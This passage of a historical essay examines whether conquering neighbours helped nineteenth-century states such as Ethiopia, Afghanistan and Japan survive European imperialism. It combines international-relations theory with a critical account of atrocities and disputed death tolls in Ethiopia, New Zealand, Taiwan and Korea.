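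He used this support mainly against people inside the borders that Britain and Russia were drawing around his country. After putting down several revolts, he subdued the Hazaras of the central highlands between 1891 and 1893. In the winter of 1895–96 he conquered Kafiristan, a mountain region in the northeast with its own religion, and forced its people to convert to Islam.

Before Abdur Rahman conquered Kafiristan, Britain had agreed in November 1893 to place most of it on the Afghan side of the frontier with India. In the same agreement, he gave up his claims to other areas, including Swat and Chitral. His army therefore took possession of land that Britain had assigned to him, whereas Menelik had garrisons in the south before any power recognised his borders.

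He depended on Britain for protection against Russia. Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, in the northwest, in 1885, and Russia kept the district. Russia went no further, mainly because Britain was ready to go to war. The two empires then marked Afghanistan's border with Russia. A strong ruler in Kabul made Afghanistan more useful to Britain as a buffer, and his conquests may have encouraged Britain to leave him in charge.

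Afghanistan fitted the definition of a protectorate, though Britain did not usually call it one. The country took charge of its own foreign relations only in 1919. Abdur Rahman fell somewhere between an independent conqueror and a junior partner. He commanded his own army, kept the land he took and allowed no British garrison. But he relied on Britain for money and for protection from Russia, and in return Britain controlled his foreign policy.

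### How far conquest explains who survived

The table adds Ethiopia and Japan to the five other cases. The last column gives explanations that do not rely on conquest.

| State | Whom it conquered or brought under closer control | Outcome by 1914 | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Oromo, Harar, Kaffa and other southern peoples | Independent | Mountains, competing arms suppliers and a weak European opponent |
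| Japan | Taiwan and Korea | Independent | The sea, reform at home, a strong navy and the alliance with Britain |
| Egypt | Sudan and, for a time, Syria | Under British occupation from 1882 | Foreign debt and the importance of the Suez Canal |
| Merina kingdom | Much of Madagascar | French colony from 1896 | The British-French exchange of 1890, and weakness at home |
| Samori Touré's states | The upper Niger, then northern Ivory Coast | Defeated by France in 1898 | Loss of arms supplies and no great power to help him |
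| Siam | Lao and Malay dependencies | Independent, but much smaller | Buffer between British and French colonies |
| Afghanistan | Hazaras and Kafiristan | Self-governing, with Britain in control of foreign relations | Buffer between Britain and Russia, and mountains |

All seven states conquered their neighbours, so conquest explains very little about why only some of them survived. The amount of land they ruled does not explain it either. Egypt ruled a much larger area than Japan and still lost its independence, and Siam survived while its territory shrank.

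Relations among the powers explain more about which states survived. Siam and Afghanistan each lay between two empires that preferred to keep a state there. Madagascar lost that kind of protection when Britain and France settled their claims, and the 1898 agreement left Samori with no rivalry to exploit. Egypt and Ethiopia are exceptions. Egypt fell despite the rivalry between Britain and France, because Britain cared greatly about the Suez Canal and France stood aside in 1882. Ethiopia won at Adwa even though Britain had accepted Italy's claim.

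Debt also affected which states survived. European creditors contributed directly to Egypt's loss of independence, and the indemnity tied the Merina kingdom's customs revenue to a French bank. Menelik had also borrowed against Harar's customs, but he repaid the loan before he fought Italy. Siam avoided foreign loans until 1905. Conquest could make debt problems worse when garrisons cost more than a province paid in taxes, as in much of Sudan and Madagascar.

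A ruler who could tax his people, keep an army in the field and buy modern rifles was more likely both to conquer his neighbours and to hold off a European power. Conquering states could therefore have survived more often even if conquest did nothing to help them. To test whether it helped, a historian would have to compare states of similar strength that faced the same power, some of which expanded and some of which did not. Such comparisons are hard to make because few states were that alike, and the powers often traded one territory against another.

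Seven cases that historians have picked out cannot establish a success rate. Three of the seven states were fully independent in 1914. Counting Afghanistan as a survivor would raise the result to four of seven, or 57 percent. Leaving out Siam, because it mostly reorganised land it already claimed, and counting Afghanistan as a failure would lower it to two of six, or 33 percent.

Choosing other cases would change the result again. Burma conquered Arakan in the 1780s and Assam by the early 1820s, which brought its troops to the border of British India. Britain went to war with Burma in 1824, took both regions and had annexed the rest of the country by 1886. Historians are also more likely to study states that expanded and then survived or put up a long fight, because those states left more records and drew more attention. A ruler who raided his neighbours for a few years and then lost to a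 small colonial force might not appear in the comparison.

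## When is attacking a weaker neighbour safer than allying with it?

A threatened ruler can gain a weaker neighbour's strength by conquering it or, if both fear the same enemy, by allying with it. Political scientists have long argued over which course states usually take and which serves them better. They have mostly studied the great powers of Europe, so their conclusions may not fully apply to a kingdom like Shewa.

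### An illustration

In a hypothetical example, a threatened state has a strength of 60, its rival has 100 and a neighbour has 30. Suppose the rival will not attack a state with at least 70 percent of the rival's strength. The threatened state has only 60 percent, so it is in danger.

If the state conquers the neighbour, it loses 5 in the fighting and gains 15, half of the neighbour's strength, giving it 60 − 5 + 15 = 70, just enough to deter the rival. If it waits and the rival takes the neighbour without losses, the rival gains the 15 instead, and the state has 60 to the rival's 115, or 52 percent. Yamagata feared this outcome if a rival took Korea.

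An alliance gives the state 60 plus whatever part of the 30 the neighbour actually contributes. Conquest adds a net 10, so the alliance is better if the neighbour contributes more than a third of its strength. In general, this threshold is the share of the neighbour's strength that conquest would yield, minus the cost of conquest as a share of that strength. Here that is 1/2 − 5/30 = 1/3.

| Situation | Threatened state's side | Rival's side | Ratio |
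|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| The state conquers the neighbour | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| The rival takes the neighbour | 60 | 115 | 52% |
| Alliance, neighbour contributes half | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| Alliance, neighbour contributes everything | 90 | 100 | 90% |

Even a half-hearted ally makes a state safer than conquering the same neighbour would. Conquest is safer only when the state expects very little help from the neighbour, perhaps because it might change sides, or when the rival is about to take the neighbour and an alliance would not stop it. The choice also depends on how much the state would lose in the war. If it would lose nothing, an ally would have to contribute more than half of its strength to be the better choice. If it would lose 15 or more, an ally that contributed anything at all would be better.

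### Fear and the advantage of attack

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why states that only want safety may still threaten each other. No authority above them enforces agreements, and a government that means well today cannot bind its successors. Each state therefore looks after its own defence, and many of the steps it takes to become safer make others less safe, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma.

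The danger is greatest for states that are easy to destroy. Jervis writes that such a state has more reason either to join a larger and safer unit or to be very suspicious of others, keep a large army and perhaps attack at the slightest provocation.

Much depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. Jervis says the offence has the advantage when destroying another army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. The security dilemma is at its worst when "the only route to security lies through expansion", because even a state that wants no more land must then act like an aggressor. When defence is easier, a small state can hold off a larger one, and several states can strengthen their defences at once without much endangering each other. In the illustration, better defences would lower the 70 percent that the state needs. If 60 percent were enough, it would already be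 safe and have no reason to attack.

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. In the model, peace is the only outcome when defence has an extreme advantage, and war is the only outcome when offence does. Even while peace lasts, states become worse off as attacking gets easier, because they have to spend more on arms to deter each other.

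Leaders often misjudge this balance. Prussia's quick, easy victories under Bismarck convinced most European governments that the next war would also favour the attacker. In 1914 they rushed to attack, and trenches and machine guns stopped them. A government that wrongly believes conquest is easy will set the cost in the illustration far too low.

John Mearsheimer makes a stronger case for expansion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Gowan explains in *A Calculus of Power* that the argument rests on two uncertainties. A great power cannot know how large a lead over its neighbours would be safe, and cannot predict what its rivals will be able to do in ten or twenty years. Mearsheimer concludes that for great powers "the best way to ensure their security is to achieve hegemony now", before another great power can challenge them. He also thinks that attackers have succeeded more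 often than his critics allow. By this reasoning, the state in the illustration should not stop at 70, since a small error in its estimates would leave it exposed.

Other scholars who share Mearsheimer's starting point disagree about how far a state should expand. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest, describes the dispute as whether states seek only enough power or as much as they can get. *Offensive Realism*, a review in the magazine America, asks why the most committed expansionists have so often been destroyed if expansion is the best way to survive, and suggests that Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany might have lasted if they had held back. This is a serious objection to seeking hegemony, but a weaker one to expansion by a state like Menelik's, which took land from much weaker neighbours and made peace with the European powers around it.

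### Whom would the neighbour rather join?

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt finds that threatened states usually balance and rarely bandwagon. In his theory, the threat a country poses depends on its total power, how close it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), he adds that theories based only on the distribution of power predict alliances badly.

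This matters for the illustration because the neighbour also has to decide whom to fear. The threatened state is right next to it and twice as strong. If the rival is far away, or the threatened state has just conquered someone else, the neighbour may well consider the threatened state the greater danger. *Walt* (2008), a blogger's notes on another of Walt's articles, quotes Walt's advice to join "those who cannot readily dominate their allies". For the neighbour, that rules out the rival, but it may also rule out the threatened state.

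A state that attacks can therefore push its neighbour towards the rival. If the neighbour escaped conquest and gave the rival all of its 30, the ratio would fall to 60 against 130, or 46 percent. This is worse than if the rival had conquered the neighbour, because a willing ally contributes more than a defeated enemy. Something like this happened in Madagascar, where France used its treaties with Sakalava chiefs as a reason to attack the Merina kingdom.

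In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) objects that Walt studied only states that already faced a serious threat, which naturally look for protection. Schweller argues that states also join the stronger side out of "appetite as well as fear", and that Walt's method leaves out most of those cases. He defines a state's interest as what it would sacrifice to gain what it wants minus what it would sacrifice to keep what it has. States that would sacrifice more to keep what they have are satisfied, and he calls the strong ones lions and the weak ones lambs. States that would sacrifice more to gain what they want seek change. Among these, wolves have unlimited aims and start wars of conquest, while jackals have limited aims and follow a stronger aggressor for a share of what it takes.

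A threatened state's third choice is to help its rival take the neighbour and divide the gains. In 1500 Ferdinand of Aragon made a secret treaty with Louis XII of France to conquer and divide the kingdom of Naples. Once they had it, they quarrelled over the spoils and began a series of wars for Italy that lasted, with a few breaks, for nearly sixty years.

Schweller notes that a jackal may also want security from the lion, the stronger aggressor it follows, since the land it gains could help it resist if the lion later turned on it. The illustration suggests that this gain can be very small. If the state and its rival split the neighbour's useful half equally and lost nothing in the fighting, the state would have 67.5 and its rival 107.5. The state's ratio to its rival would rise only from 60 to 63 percent, and there would no longer be a neighbour to ally with. The state would still be too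 weak to deter an attack, so it would depend on its rival's good faith.

### What leaders overrate

In *Imperial Temptations*, Jack Snyder (2003) says he thinks leaders regularly expect too much from conquest, and he calls their arguments "myths of empire". These leaders believe that the attacker has a natural advantage, that the enemy is dangerous if left alone but will collapse if hit hard, and that other countries will join whoever shows the most force. They also exaggerate what they will gain. Before the First World War, for example, some Germans expected Central Africa to strengthen Germany as India had supposedly strengthened Britain.

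Expansion also moves the dangerous frontier outwards, as Japan found in Manchuria. Snyder writes that when Britain conquered what is now Pakistan, its unstable border moved to Afghanistan. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour complaining that every few years he found a new area Britain had to guard to protect the approaches to India, and that these approaches kept getting further from India.

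The illustration omits two of the drawbacks of conquest that Snyder describes. Conquered people may revolt, so the conqueror has to keep troops among them. If the state needed 10 of its 70 for garrisons, it would have 60 left to face its rival and would be no safer than before the war. Conquest can also alarm other countries. If an outside state with a strength of 20 joined the rival in response, the ratio would be 70 to 120, or 58 percent, and the state would be weaker relative to its opponents than before the war. Jervis gives the example of Bismarck, who wanted to keep the peace after 1871 but found it hard to get other powers to cooperate because they remembered his earlier wars.

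Snyder wrote this essay to argue against the American policy of preventive war, and he mostly discusses empires that had already overreached. This selection makes conquest look worse than a full list of wars would. But the mechanisms he describes also appear in other cases. For example, Samori's siege of Sikasso set off a revolt in his own state.

Even if no one revolts and no outsider is alarmed, conquest may not keep the state safe if its rival grows. Suppose the rival doubles its strength to 200 after the state has conquered its neighbour. The state's strength of 70 is now 35 percent of the rival's, and it would need 140 to be safe. Each conquest adds a net 10, so the state would have to conquer eight such neighbours in all, and few states have that many within reach. Three allies would be enough if they contributed everything they had, or six if they contributed half.

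Much smaller growth by the rival would also undo the gain. The conquest raised the ratio from 60 to 70 percent. If the state did not grow afterwards, the ratio would fall back to 60 percent once the rival had grown by a sixth, which would take just over three years at 5 percent a year.

Conquest could have a lasting effect if the new land made the state grow as fast as its rival. Menelik traded southern goods for rifles, which did something like this for a time, but by 1935 Ethiopia had fallen far behind Italy.

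### The Musket Wars

New Zealand in the early nineteenth century shows what can happen when every group has reason to fear being attacked next. Māori lived in independent tribes that had no common ruler and had long fought one another. Then traders on European ships began to sell muskets, which reached some tribes years before others. In the wars that followed, from about 1807 to the early 1840s, as many as 20,000 people may have died, out of a Māori population of perhaps 100,000.

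Ngāpuhi, a tribe from the far north, were among the first to use muskets in battle. They had only a few, and in about 1807 their neighbours Ngāti Whātua ambushed and defeated them at Moremonui. One of the survivors, Hongi Hika, concluded that he needed many more. In 1820 he sailed to England, where he met King George IV and received valuable presents. On the way home, he exchanged most of them in Sydney for several hundred muskets. In September 1821 he led about 2,000 men with perhaps 1,000 muskets against Ngāti Pāoa, who had hardly any, near present-day Auckland. The next year he attacked the Waikato tribes at their fortress of Matakitaki. Many of the people inside had never faced gunfire, and hundreds died in the crush as they tried to escape across its ditches.

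After this no tribe could safely do without muskets. Tribes paid for them with pigs, potatoes and dressed flax, and captives did much of the work. A tribe could therefore raid its neighbours and buy more muskets with the flax its captives dressed. Even a tribe that bought muskets only to protect itself became more dangerous to its neighbours, an example of what Jervis calls the security dilemma.

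Waikato armed themselves and in turn attacked the tribes of Taranaki, to the southwest. When they took the fortress of Pukerangiora in December 1831, they killed or captured perhaps 1,200 people. Pressure from Waikato had already driven Ngāti Toa south from their home at Kāwhia in 1821. Led by their chief Te Rauparaha and joined by people from northern Taranaki, Ngāti Toa seized land around Kapiti Island, some 300 kilometres away, which was a good place to trade with European ships. In about 1824 a coalition of tribes from the surrounding region sent a force, which some estimates put at 2,000 men, to drive Te Rauparaha off the island. This was balancing of the kind Walt describes, but Ngāti Toa won and soon began to attack the South Island.

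Māori groups fought not only from fear but also because custom required them to answer past killings and insults, and chiefs wanted prestige and captives. Hongi Hika crushed Ngāti Whātua in 1825 to avenge Moremonui. Fear is a much better explanation for every tribe's rush to buy muskets than for its choice of whom to attack.

Having muskets first gave Hongi Hika a great lead in weapons, but it lasted only a few years. By the 1830s most tribes had muskets, and they had rebuilt their fortresses with trenches and banks that gave cover from gunfire. Attackers suffered heavier losses and won less decisively, and the wars died down, partly because Christianity was spreading.

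### The conquest of the Moriori

Some of the people driven from their homes by these wars went on to conquer the Moriori, who had taken no part in them. The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and numbered about 1,700 in 1835. For centuries they had followed a law against killing one another, which they traced to an ancestor named Nunuku.

The invaders were from Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, two tribes of northern Taranaki. They had moved south during the wars to the area around what is now Wellington, but they were not safe there either, because Waikato might come after them and fighting had broken out among the tribes that had settled the region together. Māori who had visited the Chathams on sealing ships reported that the islands were rich in food and their people had no real weapons and did not fight.

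In November 1835 the two tribes seized a European ship, the *Lord Rodney*, and made its captain carry them across. About 500 people went on the first voyage and another 400 on the second, with guns, clubs, axes and many tonnes of seed potatoes. The first group arrived weak and sick from the crowded ship, and Moriori helped them recover. The newcomers then began walking across the islands and claiming the land.

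Moriori men met at a place called Te Awapātiki to decide what to do. Some younger men wanted to fight, since Moriori outnumbered the newcomers by nearly two to one. The elders insisted on keeping Nunuku's law, and the men agreed to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The newcomers attacked before Moriori could make the offer. According to some accounts, they mistook the meeting for preparations for war. They killed about 300 people, roughly one in six, and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were alive. Disease killed many, and Moriori elders recorded that others had died of despair.

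The illustration counts a neighbour only as 30 units of strength and leaves out its interests, so a war that destroys half of what the neighbour has looks like a gain of 15. The Moriori lost their land, their freedom and most of their people in the conquest.

The attack also added very little to the invaders' security. They gained captives who grew food for them, but no fighters against Waikato or their rivals around Wellington. The sea protected them from those enemies, and would have done so even if they had settled beside the Moriori in peace. From the invaders' point of view, the best argument for attacking was that they could not be sure a larger population would stay peaceful, and that in their experience land belonged to those who could take and hold it. But the Moriori had already fed and nursed them when they were too weak to fight.

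Within about five years, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama were at war with each other on the islands. A government magistrate ended the enslavement of the Moriori in 1863. In 1870 New Zealand's Native Land Court awarded more than 97 percent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga because they had conquered it, although most of them had already returned to Taranaki.

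## What did the conquests cost the people who were conquered?

The people Ethiopia and Japan conquered lost land and freedom, and many died. Menelik's government did not count its southern subjects or its victims, so the Ethiopian evidence comes mostly from a few foreign travellers and the conquered peoples' own traditions. Japanese officials recorded figures for Taiwan and Korea, but they had reasons to understate some of them.

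### Farmers under the neftenya-gabbar system

The *neftenya* ("men with guns") were soldiers and officers whom the government settled in garrison towns across the south. Instead of paying them, it assigned each one local farming households, called *gabbar*. An ordinary soldier might receive a handful, and a high officer dozens or more.

Alexander Bulatovich, a Russian cavalry officer who toured the western Oromo lands in 1896 and 1897, saw the system when it was new. His *From Entotto to the River Baro* describes a very small tax, at most a unit of salt a year for each family. Labour was the real burden. Families could not leave their land, and they had to work either for the governor of the region or for the soldiers and officers who lived off it. He estimated that 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers were stationed among 1.2 to 1.5 million people. On those figures, each soldier lived off about 30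 to 50 people, or six to ten families of five.

A gabbar gave his neftenya part of the harvest, and often honey or livestock. He worked the neftenya's fields, built his house and fences and carried his baggage, while the women of the gabbar's own household ground the neftenya's grain. By one estimate this took a third of a farmer's working time. When a neftenya died, the gabbar went on serving the neftenya's family.

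The government also took land. Where it measured the fields, it commonly left about a third to the local chief and granted much of the rest to soldiers, officials and churches, so many farmers became tenants on land their families had worked for generations. By the early twentieth century the south supplied most of the state's revenue, and the government had reduced its demands on northern peasants.

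The system did not cover the whole south. A few kingdoms that had submitted early, such as Jimma, paid tribute instead, and soldiers raided the lowland herders for cattle. Settlers were brutal in some places and came to cooperate with their neighbours in others. They included Oromo, Gurage and Tigrayans as well as Amhara. Landlords were comparably harsh in parts of the north, such as Gojjam.

The neftenya-gabbar system lasted about half a century. The Italian occupation disrupted it after 1936, and Emperor Haile Selassie's government formally abolished it in 1941. But landlords kept much of the land, and tenants kept giving them a share of the crop until a new military government nationalised all rural land in 1975.

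### Arsi, Wolaita and Kaffa

More than 12,000 Oromo fighters died at Azule in September 1886, according to *Genocidal Violence in the Making of Nation and State in Ethiopia* (Bulcha, 2005). Weeks later the Shewan commander, Menelik's uncle Darge Sahle Selassie, summoned the defeated Arsi to Anole. Thousands came, and Darge's men killed some and mutilated others, cutting off the men's hands and the women's breasts.

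This account relies heavily on Arsi oral tradition, and some Ethiopians deny that the mutilations happened, or that women were among the victims. Other cases make the account easier to believe. Emperor Tewodros had the hands and feet of 25 Oromo hostages cut off in 1865, and after Adwa Menelik's side cut off the right hand and left foot of about 800 captured askaris. Nobody knows how many people Darge's men mutilated.

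The Italian envoy Pietro Antonelli, who went with Menelik on earlier campaigns against the Arsi, described thirty or forty thousand men running forward together, burning houses and destroying crops. After eight or ten hours, he said, they came back with cattle, women and children, having killed the able-bodied men and the old. Soldiers later received much of the best Arsi grazing land. Four years after the conquest, travellers saw Arsi people for sale in markets.

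Menelik led the army that attacked Wolaita in 1894, after its king, Tona, refused to pay tribute. Wolaita's trenches slowed the first assault, but the defenders could do little against rifles. J. G. Vanderheym, a French traveller who went with the army, called the campaign "some kind of infernal hunting" with people as the game, and wrote that the mules kept turning aside from fresh corpses. Menelik gave back some of the cattle his men had seized but still took 36,000 head to Addis Ababa. He had Tona baptised and later made him governor of his former kingdom.

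An army of about 30,000 men invaded Kaffa in December 1896, against opponents who had mostly spears and outdated guns. King Gaki Sherocho avoided capture for nine months, while the invaders burned one village after another and took the women and children they found hiding in the forests. In one account, as the soldiers led him away in chains, the king threw his gold ring into the Gojeb river and said that the kingdom had ended. He died in captivity about twenty years later.

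Bulatovich returned to Ethiopia and joined the army that marched from Kaffa to Lake Turkana in 1898. His second book describes several dozen captive women and children dying on the march, many of them from thirst. After a campaign against the Dizi, a people south of Kaffa, he wrote in his diary that killing such "peaceful, industrious people" was especially immoral, but he stayed with the expedition.

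### Enslavement

Captives were part of the soldiers' reward on these campaigns. Ras Tesemma, one of Menelik's leading generals, told a French officer in 1899 that until then he had made war to kill, pillage and collect livestock and slaves. He added that Menelik now wanted this to stop.

The suffering went on for decades, even among people who had barely resisted. In 1912 soldiers rounded up about 40,000 of the Gimira, neighbours of Kaffa, and drove them north. Half reportedly died on the way, and the rest became slaves. The anthropologist Eike Haberland thought the Dizi had probably numbered between 50,000 and 100,000 before the conquest and scarcely more than 20,000 in 1974. He attributed this fall of 60 to 80 percent to oppression, abduction, famine and disease. Bulcha says more than 90 percent of the Dizi lost their lives, which is more than Haberland's figures support.

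### Where the death tolls come from

The often-repeated claim that the conquest killed half of the Oromo comes from a single sentence in which Bulatovich wrote of the "dreadful annihilation of more than half the population". Sori (2025), in *Resistance Against Oppression and State Violence*, still quotes it. Bulatovich arrived about ten years after the main western campaigns. He estimated the remaining population from the number of chiefs, soldiers and farms, and called his result "very rough". Nobody had counted the people before the conquest, so he could judge the loss only from what he heard and the empty land he saw.

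Bulcha answers that Bulatovich was a friend of Menelik and had no reason to exaggerate, and that a French missionary who had lived among the Oromo for decades gave similar estimates. This is a good reply to a charge of bias, but neither man had a reliable starting figure.

The famine of 1888–92 makes it harder to tell how many deaths the conquests caused. Rinderpest, a cattle plague, killed around nine-tenths of the herds in the worst-hit areas, and drought and locusts followed. By some estimates, a third of Ethiopia's people died, in the north as well as the south. Bulatovich, who passed through about five years later, blamed both the conquest and the plague for the loss of livestock in the far west, but blamed only the conquest for the loss of people.

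If both estimates were right and the south's death rate in the famine matched the rest of the country's, then of every 100 people in the south, about 33 would have died in the famine and at least 17 more would have been lost to war, enslavement or flight. The conquest would then explain only about a third of the loss. This figure is only as reliable as the two guesses behind it, and the causes also overlapped. A family whose cattle and grain had gone to Menelik's soldiers was more likely to starve, so the conquest helped cause some of the famine deaths.

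Bulcha estimates that the whole south lost at least four to five million people, including those who died of disease and those whom the conquerors sold into slavery, as well as those killed. He assumes that most regions suffered as the far southwest did in 1898. But the violence varied greatly, and Jimma, one of the most densely populated kingdoms, escaped most of it.

Bulcha cites a figure of about 119,000 men, women and children killed in Wolaita in less than two weeks. The figure in Wolaita oral tradition is almost the same, 118,000, so the two may have a common origin. In the same tradition, 90,000 of Menelik's soldiers also died, which cannot be right because he led about 100,000 men against Italy little more than a year later. The number of Wolaita dead may therefore be far too high as well, although Vanderheym's description leaves no doubt that there was a massacre.

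Frank de Halpert, an adviser to Haile Selassie, visited Kaffa in 1933 and judged from its abandoned villages that it had lost three-quarters of its people. Some had died in the war, others had been taken in slave raids that continued for decades, and others had fled. Some writers put Kaffa's population before the conquest at 1.5 million, but this is hard to believe, since Bulatovich found no more than that in a much larger region to the north.

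Historians generally accept that the wars in Arsi, Wolaita and Kaffa killed very large numbers of people, many of them civilians, and that mass enslavement followed. Bahru Zewde, a leading historian of modern Ethiopia, ranks the Wolaita campaign among the bloodiest of Menelik's wars. Historians do not agree on a total, and no count supports figures in the millions.

Scholars also disagree about whether the killing was genocide. The 1948 United Nations convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. Bulcha uses a wider term, "genocidal killing", which covers crippling a group so that it can no longer act together. He writes that Darge meant to subdue and exploit the Arsi, not to exterminate them. If so, the atrocity at Anole would be hard to prove as genocide under the convention. The destruction of the Gimira and Dizi went further,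 though greed for slaves explains it better than a wish to destroy them as peoples.

### Resistance in Taiwan

Local officials and notables in Taiwan declared a republic in May 1895 to avoid Japanese rule. Japanese troops landed within days but did not take Tainan, in the south, until October. They lost 164 men in battle and more than 4,600 to disease. An estimated 14,000 people died on the Taiwanese side, many of them civilians, but this figure is much less certain.

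Guerrillas in Taiwan fought the Japanese until 1902. In June 1896 Japanese soldiers in Yunlin, in western Taiwan, responded to an attack by burning dozens of villages and killing perhaps 6,000 people. Goto Shinpei, who ran the civil administration, later reported that the Japanese had killed 11,950 "bandits" between 1898 and 1902. Some of these were guerrillas whom officials had invited to surrender ceremonies and then shot.

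Indigenous peoples in the mountains held out longer. Their forests contained camphor, a valuable export, and Japan pushed a line of guard posts and electrified fences into their land. In 1910 it began a five-year campaign to disarm them. In 1914 several thousand soldiers and police attacked the Truku, who had perhaps 2,500 fighters.

In October 1930 Seediq men, angry about forced labour and police abuse, killed 134 Japanese at Wushe, most at a school sports day. Japan sent troops with artillery and aircraft. More than 600 of the roughly 1,200 people in the communities that had rebelled died, many by suicide. The following April, men from a rival Seediq group killed about 200 of the survivors, who were living under Japanese guard.

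### The "righteous armies", the land survey and the March First movement

Japan disbanded the Korean army in August 1907. Many of its soldiers joined the "righteous armies", bands of volunteers who fought Japanese control. Japanese military records up to 1911 list about 17,700 volunteers killed, 3,700 wounded and 2,100 captured, compared with 136 dead on the Japanese side. Many Korean historians think the records undercount the Korean toll.

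The Japanese numbers are suspicious because they show more people killed than wounded, and battles usually wound more people than they kill. Either most of the wounded escaped, or soldiers killed many who were wounded or had surrendered. The Japanese commander had warned that he would hold whole villages responsible for rebels they sheltered, so some of the dead were probably villagers. Frederick McKenzie, a journalist who travelled through the area in 1907, found the town of Chechon burned to the ground.

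Between 1910 and 1918 the colonial government in Korea surveyed all farmland and told owners to register it. Later studies of the registers found that officials accepted nearly all private claims, so the older Korean estimate that Japan used the survey to seize 40 percent of the land is much too high. The survey still harmed people. The government kept fields that had belonged to the Korean crown and state, many tenants lost customary rights to stay on the land they farmed, and better records allowed the government to collect more tax.

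On 1 March 1919 thirty-three Koreans signed a declaration of independence from Japan in Seoul, and mostly peaceful demonstrations spread across the country. Police and soldiers fired on many of the demonstrations. At the village of Cheam-ri in April, Japanese soldiers shut about twenty men in a church, shot them and set the building on fire. Japanese and Korean casualty figures for the whole movement differ widely.

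| | Japanese official figures | Korean nationalist figures |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 553 | About 7,500 |
| Wounded | 1,409 | About 16,000 |
| Arrested | About 12,500 | About 46,000 |

The higher figures come largely from Park Eun-sik, a Korean exile in Shanghai who had to rely on reports smuggled out of the country. In 2019 South Korea's National Institute of Korean History published a database, based on Japanese, Korean and missionary records, that puts the dead at between 725 and 934. The Japanese count was therefore too low, and Park's was probably much too high, although some deaths surely went unrecorded.

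The protests did bring some changes, though Japan kept control of Korea. It stopped using military police for everyday policing, ended flogging, which it had kept only for Koreans, and allowed Korean-language newspapers.

### Colonial conquest, reunification or state-building?

Ethiopians still argue about whether Menelik's conquests were colonial. Bulcha says they were, and the best evidence for this is the system of land and labour, in which armed settlers of a different language and religion took much of the land and lived off the work of the people on it. Menelik also claimed territory in the same terms as the European powers. Bulatovich, who watched Menelik's troops set up garrisons near Lake Turkana, remarked that any other power that wanted the region could now consider it lost.

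Defenders of the reunification view say that Menelik recovered lands that earlier Christian emperors had ruled or influenced. The sociologist Donald Levine wrote of an "ingathering of peoples with deep historical affinities". Kaffa's history gives this view some support, because the Ethiopian emperor Sarsa Dengel persuaded its rulers to adopt Christianity in the sixteenth century, and a church there still kept an altar tablet bearing his name. But he had died three centuries before Menelik's army arrived, and Christianity in Kaffa had largely faded by then. The argument is weaker still for the Gimira and the peoples around Lake Turkana. Old ties to a kingdom also do not show that people wanted to rejoin it.

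A third view is that Menelik built a state by force, much as other rulers did. Northern emperors had been just as violent within the north. In 1878 Yohannes ordered the Muslims of Wallo to become Christians, and his troops killed many who refused. The southern kingdoms had empires of their own. Kaffa had annexed small Gimira states, and Tona of Wolaita tried to make clients of two of his neighbours. People from conquered groups could also rise in Menelik's service if they adopted the language and religion of the court.

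The third view best explains how the expansion began, while the colonial view better describes what most southern farmers lived under afterwards. The two are compatible, since many states have grown by colonising the land next to them. Kelecha (2023), in *Political and ideological legacy of Ethiopia's contested nation-building*, criticises both the colonial view and the view of the conquests as modernisation.

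The argument matters in Ethiopian politics because each view supports a different kind of state. If the south was a colony, its peoples have a claim to self-determination, and the 1995 constitution gives every "nation, nationality and people" the right to secede. If Menelik reunited an old country, that right looks like a threat to the country. Many Ethiopians also honour him as the victor of Adwa.

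In 2014 the regional government of Oromia opened a monument at Anole in the form of a hand holding a severed breast. In June 2020 gunmen killed the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa, a week after he criticised Menelik in an interview. More than a hundred people died in the unrest that followed, and protesters in Harar pulled down a statue of Makonnen, the city's first governor under Menelik. Some of the mobs that attacked Amhara civilians called them "neftenya".

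### Did survival require it?

Menelik's defenders can argue that Ethiopia would have lost its independence without the south, and that Europeans would have taken the south anyway. But even if Ethiopia needed some of its conquests to survive, that would excuse a particular act only if the act helped defend the country and no less harmful means would have worked.

The timing of the attack on Wolaita makes it the easiest of the conquests to defend as preparation for war with Italy. The war was approaching, and after the cattle plague Menelik was going to need food for a large army. At about 100 kilograms of meat a head, 36,000 cattle could have given 100,000 men a kilogram a day for just over five weeks. Bilisummaa, an Oromo political website, says that captives from Wolaita also carried food and ammunition to Adwa. Even if this is true, killing civilians did not provide any cattle or porters.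 Menelik had demanded tribute from Tona before he attacked, so he might have accepted payment and let the kingdom survive, as he did in Jimma.

Darge used terror at Anole to try to end Arsi resistance, and it may have worked for a while. But he had already won the battle, and some Arsi kept fighting for years.

Kaffa fell after Adwa, when the highlands were already safe. If Menelik wanted to keep Britain out, he could have sought Kaffa's submission on terms like Jimma's. The round-up of the Gimira in 1912 had no connection with defence, and came four years after the European powers had recognised most of Ethiopia's borders.

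The neftenya-gabbar system maintained the garrisons that supported Ethiopia's claim to the south, and something like it may have been unavoidable in the 1890s. That does not explain why it lasted another forty years, when the government could have limited the labour that peasants owed and replaced it with a fixed tax.

Europeans might well have treated the people of the south no better than Menelik's soldiers did. Germany killed most of the Herero people in what is now Namibia after they rebelled in 1904. That example weakens the claim that the conquered would have been better off under a European power, but it does not justify what Menelik's soldiers did.

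Even where conquest helped Ethiopia escape partition, it is open to the objection that most of the people Menelik conquered had not attacked Ethiopia and had no part in Italy's plans. Defending oneself against an attacker is different from taking a third party's land and freedom to fund the defence. Independence was worth as much to Kaffa and Wolaita as it was to Shewa. Emergencies may sometimes justify using what belongs to someone else, but whoever uses it must then return it and pay compensation. Menelik instead gave southern land to his soldiers permanently.

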